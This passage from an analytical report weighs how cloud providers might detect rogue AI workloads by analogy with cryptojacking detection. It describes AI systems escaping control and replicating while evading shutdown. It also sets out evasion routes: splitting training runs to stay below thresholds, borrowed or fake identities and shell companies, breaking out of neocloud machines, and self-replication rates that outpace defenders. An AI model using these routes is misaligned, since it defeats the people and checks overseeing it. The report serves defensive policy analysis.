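operations a second, or 1,000 H100s at full speed. Suppose that a developer splits this run into 200 jobs, each using 10,000 H100s for about 14 hours. Each job uses only 5 × 10²³ operations, which is below the threshold for the total, but its speed is ten times the threshold for speed. The provider would therefore mark every piece as potential training, and the pieces would add up to the full run. If the developer used only 500 chips at a time to stay below the speed threshold, training would take more than six years.

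Seferis and Fist argue that disguising training wouldn't help a developer much, because the developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. Their method also calculates operations from the rented hardware, so it doesn't rely on the classifiers that some disguises defeated. The drawback is more false alarms, because a service that ran inference on more than 1,000 H100s could exceed the speed threshold without training anything. Seferis and Fist accept this because so few companies would face an inspection.

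A developer could also run the pieces at the same time on different clusters, which would then have to exchange updates to the model, ordinarily after every step. Newer methods need about 500 times less communication, but researchers had tested them only on small models with four servers. Even then, the traffic from a large model could be conspicuous. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so a cluster that sent a copy every 500 steps would send 400 terabytes over 100,000 steps. For a model with a billion weights, the total would be only 400 gigabytes, which could pass for ordinary traffic.

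Seferis and Fist write that their method would fail if the clusters hardly communicated during training. For example, a developer might train separate parts of a model independently and combine them at the end.

A developer could also evade the procedure by using false identities. The procedure adds up each customer's jobs, so a developer that rented machines through ten apparently unrelated companies could keep each total low. Providers could also look for heavy traffic between customers, but the published procedure starts from a single customer's jobs.

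Pooling records also raises questions of confidentiality and competition law. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. A provider would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of computing elsewhere. They also suggest that the government collect total usage for each region every six months to look for a rise in jobs below the threshold, but a rogue AI with 100 chips would hardly change such a total.

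### An AI with a borrowed identity

Identity checks are designed for customers who are people or organisations. An AI is neither, so it would have to use someone else's identity.

The simplest way to avoid customer verification is to take over an existing account. The provider checked the real owner when the account opened, and a thief with the right credentials may never face another check. An AI that runs unauthorized work on its developer's account avoids the check in the same way.

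An AI could also persuade or pay a person to open an account. That person would pass the check using their real identity, perhaps without knowing that the client was an AI. The provider would then have a name to give investigators, which is one purpose of record keeping. The name could help them shut down the AI's other accounts, but probably only after the AI had used the first one.

An AI could hide more easily behind a company. The Commerce Department's proposal would require the provider to identify the company's beneficial owners, but it defines a beneficial owner as an individual. If an AI gave all the instructions and a human director only signed the forms, the provider could verify the director without learning that the AI was in control.

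Stolen or forged documents would fool some providers but not others. A 20-minute check may catch a careless forgery, but perhaps not one that uses a real person's details. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers borrow the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report. This is practical for the few customers who want tens of thousands of chips, but it would be much too expensive to do for every customer who wants a single chip.

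An AI could also claim to be American. The proposal doesn't require providers to verify American customers, so it wouldn't have required either of Charles Parks's providers to check his identity.

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI would need to spread copies of itself, including obtaining money, computing power and its own weights. Models at the time could do many of the tasks, including renting cloud machines, but struggled with identity checks. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result is now mainly of historical interest. The models that Air and colleagues tested in 2026 faced no identity check because they broke into machines instead of renting them.

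Identity checks would therefore make a rogue AI's task harder and leave evidence for investigators, but they probably wouldn't stop a capable one.

### The cost to privacy

The Commerce proposal would make providers collect personal details from all their customers, including Americans, to work out which are foreign. The department asked whether providers should have to delete the details of accounts that only Americans use. Any provider that kept them would hold a large store of names, addresses and payment details, which thieves could steal and use to pass identity checks elsewhere.

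Heim and Egan argued that controls based on billing data need not reduce privacy, because providers already hold the data. A few months later, Heim and colleagues were more cautious, acknowledging the danger of misuse and government overreach. They proposed to limit this danger by applying the rules only to the few companies that use enormous amounts of computing power. Privacy laws such as the European Union's also protect individuals more strictly than companies.

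This limit would leave out most rogue AIs. An AI that rents one or two GPUs could resemble a student, a researcher or a small business, so a provider looking for it would have to check all of them. These checks would intrude on the privacy of a very large number of innocent customers.

Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove facts about a job without revealing their code or data. But the same kind of technology blocks Google's memory scan, so a provider that encouraged its use would lose evidence about less cooperative customers.

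### Weak security at smaller providers

Identity checks also depend on customers using only the machines they rented. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) covers neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. Between April and July 2026, the authors' team at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. On some, the testers could see information about other customers, read their data, or break out of a virtual machine and take full control of the underlying server. In the worst case, they could run commands on another customer's machines, which they demonstrated using two accounts of their own.

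The testers used only flaws that were already public, and AI models with their normal safeguards. They reported their findings to the providers, and either checked the repairs themselves or received written confirmation of them. Still, the tests suggest that a rogue AI might have found a way into several of these clusters.

An AI that broke out of one customer's machine into another's would not need an account for the machines it took over. The provider's records would list those machines under an innocent customer, whose identity the provider might have verified correctly.

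The largest AI developers protect themselves from such weaknesses by renting whole physical machines. Nanos and colleagues add that these developers generally give the neocloud only read-only access. Under this arrangement, the provider has no hypervisor from which to scan memory, so the developer has to do most of the monitoring itself.

Heim and colleagues think many cloud providers' default security is adequate against opportunistic attackers if customers also protect their own systems, but not against experts. They recommend stricter standards for any provider that can train leading models. A rogue AI could avoid those providers by renting single GPUs from one of the many others that offer them. The US Commerce Department's proposal would let American resellers adopt a larger provider's customer identification programme, and would encourage providers to share abuse-detection tools with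 smaller ones. This would make the checks cheaper for small companies, but it wouldn't fix the security flaws that let one customer access another's machines.

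## How far mining detection carries over to rogue AI workloads

Identity checks and reporting rules would give a provider some idea of who rents its machines and why. The provider would need detectors to find rogue AI workloads that those measures miss, but security teams designed most existing detectors to catch miners or ordinary intruders. How useful these detectors are against a rogue AI depends on why they work against miners.

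### The cases side by side

| Case | Signal | Who holds it | What marks the use as unauthorized | Delay | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's memory scan | Mining code in memory | Google | The account holder confirms that nobody approved it | Up to 30 minutes between scans | Encrypted memory |
| Parks fraud | Unpaid bills, questionable usage | The cloud providers | Nonpayment and false identities | Unknown; the fraud lasted about eight months | A customer who pays |
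| Mining campaign on AWS | Unusual logins and orders, contact with mining pools | AWS | A break with the account holder's history | Not published; miners ran within 10 minutes | An intruder who behaves like the owner |
| LLMjacking | Calls to hosted models, rising costs | The model's provider and the customer | The customer doesn't recognise the calls | From 20 minutes to more than a day for a spending alert | Low-volume use, exposed open-weight models |
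| ROME | Traffic resembling mining and network probing | Alibaba Cloud and the developer | The developer's task didn't call for it | Unknown | Extra GPU work without unusual traffic |
| OpenAI's agents | Several linked security alerts | Hugging Face and OpenAI | A break-in | 2.4 days at Hugging Face, more than eight at OpenAI | Alerts that staff dismiss or fail to connect |
| Training classifier | GPU readings | The provider or data-centre operator | Nothing, without a list of approved jobs | 5 to 30 seconds in experiments | Inference, and training inside an approved job |

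The training classifier is the fastest detector in the table, but it depends most on outside information about which work is authorized.

Miners are fairly easy to catch because five conditions usually hold: the mining computation is distinctive, few honest customers run it in a cloud, it requires contact with recognisable servers, a victim objects to the cost, and slowing the work to hide it reduces the profit.

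### A distinctive computation with few honest users

Training is fairly easy to single out because it needs a backward pass and a weight update, which leave traces in GPU readings and power draw. Inference is harder to single out, and a rogue AI's inference may involve exactly the same calculations as a legitimate customer's.

Rogue AI workloads have no good equivalent of the fixed numbers in a mining routine, because a training program can use a different number format or model design and still produce a useful model. The closest equivalent may be the weights of a known model. A developer could give cloud providers hashes of its weights without revealing the weights, and the providers could scan memory for matching pages. This idea is speculative. The scan might have to read GPU memory, and compressing the model or training it further could change most of the pages. If the rogue AI used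 a popular open-weight model, the scan would also flag many honest customers.

The second condition fails for both training and inference. Hardly anyone pays to mine in a cloud, whereas AI is one of the main reasons to rent a GPU. Bollinger and colleagues cite industry projections that inference alone would account for about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026.

A language model would still look out of place on a company's payroll server, but that server probably couldn't run one. Air and colleagues note that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs. Many of the servers that do probably run AI already, so a rogue AI would have to do most of its work on machines where that work looks normal.

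### Network contacts

A miner has to keep exchanging messages with its pool. Similarly, a rogue AI that buys or steals inference has to contact a model provider's address for each step of its reasoning. Bollinger and colleagues call this the "inference chokepoint" and consider it currently the most reliable structural point for detection. But so many legitimate programs contact the same addresses that traffic volume alone is a poor signal. The provider may have a record of the calls, though some providers let business customers turn off logging of prompts and answers.

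An AI that runs its own copy of a model doesn't need these contacts. For an agent that runs entirely on local hardware, Bollinger and colleagues rate the traces visible from outside as close to zero. The weights would still have to reach the machine once. The largest model that copied itself in the tests by Air and colleagues took up about 119 gigabytes, which over a connection of one gigabit per second would take

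119 × 8 ≈ 950 seconds,

or 16 minutes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte. That transfer would take more than two hours. It would be conspicuous on many company networks, but machines used for AI often receive files of this size.

Rogue training at a single site also needs little network traffic with the outside once the data has arrived. Training split between sites would need more, but defenders have no list of suspicious addresses for it like the one they have for mining pools.

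### A victim who objects

Whether anyone objects depends mainly on how the AI got its computing power, but also on how much it uses. Air and colleagues put the rental price of an A100 at $1–2 an hour, or $24–48 a day. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could use about $75 of hosted inference a day.

These sums are easy to miss. In the earlier example of a company that spends about $1,000 a day, an extra $48 would raise the chance of a spending alarm on a given day from 0.13% to only about 0.4%.

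Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, whereas a few GPUs can run the finished model. At $1 an hour each, 10,000 GPUs cost $240,000 a day, which very few victims would overlook. Inference and small training runs, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, may often cost too little for victims to notice.

### The cost of slowing down

A miner that hides by working slowly loses income permanently, because other miners collect the rewards in the meantime. Rahman and Tajdari compare this loss with the speed that an evader sacrifices to disguise training. The comparison is only partly right, because training at a third of full speed can still produce the same model in three times the time. An agent that runs slowly can also still write code or copy itself. Slowness would matter mainly if the agent faced a deadline, competed with faster systems or paid for its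 machines by the hour.

Slowing down also gives defenders more time. Suppose that the work takes T hours at full speed and that the chance of discovery in any hour is a small number q. The chance of finishing undiscovered is then about

e^(−qT).

If the AI works k times more slowly, T becomes kT, so slowing down helps only if it reduces q by more than a factor of k. Slowing down could reduce q almost to zero against an alarm with a fixed threshold, but an owner who inspects the machines every Monday would inspect them more times before the AI finished.

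### A base-rate example

The lack of honest miners has a large effect on precision. Suppose that a provider runs 100,000 jobs and that 100 of them are miners that the account holders didn't authorize. A signature detects 95% of the miners and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. These rates are hypothetical. The signature flags 95 miners and about one innocent job, for a precision of

95 / 96 ≈ 99%.

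Now suppose that 30,000 of the 100,000 jobs are training, and that account holders authorized all but 10 of them. The provider uses a classifier with the rates that Rahman and Tajdari found in their experiment, a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. They measured these rates on 30-second windows, but this example treats them as rates per job. The classifier flags

30,000 × 0.989 + 70,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 31,800 jobs.

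About 10 of these are targets, or 1 in 3,200.

A better classifier would barely improve this result, because about 93% of the flagged jobs really are training. A perfect classifier would flag all 30,000 training jobs and nothing else, and only 1 in 3,000 of them would be a target. If 60,000 jobs were inference and 10 of those were unauthorized, a perfect inference detector would flag all 60,000, and only 1 in 6,000 would be a target.

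A list of approved training jobs would help much more, leaving about 2,150 flags, of which 1 in 220 would be a target. A better classifier would then be worth having too. For half of the remaining flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 7,000, more than 200 times lower than the rate in the experiment.

The rates per job could differ greatly from the rates per window. An hour-long job contains 120 separate windows. If errors were independent and one positive window were enough to flag a job, the chance of a false alarm on an innocent job would be

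1 − 0.9694¹²⁰ ≈ 98%.

If the provider flagged a job only when most of its windows were positive, the chance of a false alarm would be close to zero. In practice, errors probably cluster in particular programs, so the false alarm rate would depend heavily on what customers run.

### Three routes to computing power

In 2024 METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the rogue replication threat model. Air and colleagues summarise it as a distinct class of threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the possible result as a self-sustaining population of agents that outlives its original task and that no single party can shut down everywhere.

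In the laboratory, some AI models can already break into other machines and copy themselves there. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the most successful open-weight model produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task. In a separate demonstration, a chain of copies spread across three machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes. But each target had no defences and a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, and the researchers told the model where to find it. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. Models released since then may be better at the task.

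*Stolen computing* is closest to cryptojacking. The AI has to search for a target, break in, transfer a large file and start a model server, and Air and colleagues say each of these steps can produce an observable signal. The copies in their tests used varied methods, so a signature written for one copy could miss another. Large transfers and model servers are also routine on machines used for AI, while few honest users scan other people's networks, so the break-in is a better signal than the inference that follows.

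*Paid-for computing* has no good equivalent in mining, because an AI that does useful work might pay for itself. If a copy on one A100 earned more than $48 a day, it could cover its rent and save towards a second machine. The provider would then have to rely on identity checks and any links it found between accounts. If the money came from fraud, the victims could still complain, and investigators might trace the payments to the cloud account.

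*Already-held computing* is the hardest for a cloud provider to judge. METR assessed agents inside AI companies in February and March 2026 and concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust, but METR expected this to change as capabilities improved.

The developer can set limits in advance that an outside provider can't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests caps on resources, on the number of agents and on cumulative spending. A cumulative cap can stop low, steady spending that a daily alarm misses. At $300 a day, an agent would reach a $10,000 limit on day 34, even if no single day looked unusual. The cap works only if the developer meters each agent separately and the agent can't charge its work to another budget. The same report places rogue replication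 at the edge of what an organisation deploying agents can control, partly because the organisation may not know which models are capable of it.

### How good is the precedent?

The best argument for applying mining detection to rogue AI is that a rogue AI must run on computers that somebody owns. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud providers already hold much of the relevant data and can cut off a customer. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett, so a small number of companies could monitor a large share of it. Training a leading model would require more machines than an intruder could easily steal or hide.

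Defenders also get repeated chances against an AI that keeps breaking into machines. If each intrusion has an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one in ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

An early detection could expose the AI's methods and help other companies search for it.

The main argument against applying mining detection to rogue AI is that finding most of the copies may not be enough. A victim who removes 95% of the miners on its machines recovers about 95% of the stolen computing, but if 5% of an AI's copies survive, they may be able to replace the rest. Barnett adds that it could be infeasible to prove that every copy of a model is gone, even if its developer has deleted them all.

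*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and argues that monitoring calls to models and shutting down servers become ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably. That seems too strong, because each shutdown still removes a copy. The outcome depends on how quickly defenders remove copies compared with how quickly the AI makes them. If each copy makes r lasting copies a day and survives for an average of L days, it leaves

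R = r × L

successors, and the population grows if R is greater than 1.

Air and colleagues cite the security firm Mandiant's figure that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed each copy as soon as they detected it, and the chance of detection were the same every day, the average copy would last about 14 days. The population could then sustain itself if each copy made one successful copy every two weeks. In the laboratory, making a copy took only 30 to 60 minutes. If defenders cut the median to an hour, the average copy would last about 1.4 hours, and an AI that often failed to copy itself or had trouble finding new targets would probably die out.

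Faster detection would not help on machines that nobody monitors. Even if R were below 1 everywhere else, a few copies on private GPUs could survive indefinitely and try again later. This problem is much more serious for rogue inference than for large-scale rogue training, because a model needs far fewer GPUs to run than to train. So although mining is a reasonable precedent for catching an AI while it steals computing power, it is a poor one for proving that no copies remain.

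### Would autonomous pursuers help?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) describes two ways of using AI to chase a rogue AI from machine to machine. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Vermeer compares them to a self-replicating cryptojacking program that performs useless calculations instead of mining. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for the rogue AI's copies and remove them.

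Vermeer considers these AI tools only for an extreme emergency, in which a rogue AI has spread or is likely to spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. The study's alternatives are shutting down the internet and damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than either, but calls them highly speculative. The study leaves out more local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, which would be the obvious first steps in a smaller incident.

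Defenders can speed up their response without pursuers, although speed is the simplest argument for using them. Scanners and classifiers already run automatically, and much of the delay in July 2026 came from people who dismissed alerts or failed to connect them. Bollinger and colleagues recommend that AI sort the signals while people judge the results and decide what to do. A provider could also let software suspend a job immediately and have a person review the decision afterwards. In the base-rate example, this would be reasonable for the mining signature, which stops one innocent job for every 95 miners, but not for the training classifier, which would stop more than 31,000 innocent jobs to catch 10 rogue ones. A pursuer relying on the same evidence would make the same mistakes.

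A better argument for a program that spreads by itself is that it might reach machines a provider's scanner can't inspect, such as a GPU in somebody's office. But it would usually have to break in, as the rogue AI did, and it could fail if the rogue AI had since fixed the flaw it used to get in. The program would also be running without the owner's authorization, and it could damage machines that had nothing to do with the rogue AI. If the target ran an open-weight model, the program would need some way to distinguish the rogue copy from the owner's legitimate one.

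A hunter also has to remain under control. Vermeer suspects that a hunter able to defeat an unrestrained opponent might need too much independence for people to control it reliably. A built-in kill switch would help people stop digital vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it. The defenders' main advantage is that they could give a hunter whole data centres of computing power, while the rogue AI might have to rely on what it could steal. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions on the hunter, if more computing power makes it more capable.

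Human investigators would still have to find out where the rogue AI came from. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attribution proved key to shaping international responses. A hunter that erased every copy it found could destroy the evidence of the AI's origin. Other governments might also mistake a hunter that entered their computers for a second attack.

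Scanners and well-prepared staff could plausibly be enough to contain an AI that has only a few copies on monitored cloud machines, if they can act within hours and the AI's developer cooperates. They probably wouldn't be enough once copies had spread to private machines in many countries. A pursuer might then reach some copies that nobody else could, but it couldn't show that it had found the last one. Governments could instead try to reduce the number of unmonitored machines in advance. Barnett proposes tracking AI chips, limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging those buyers to rent computing from large data centres.
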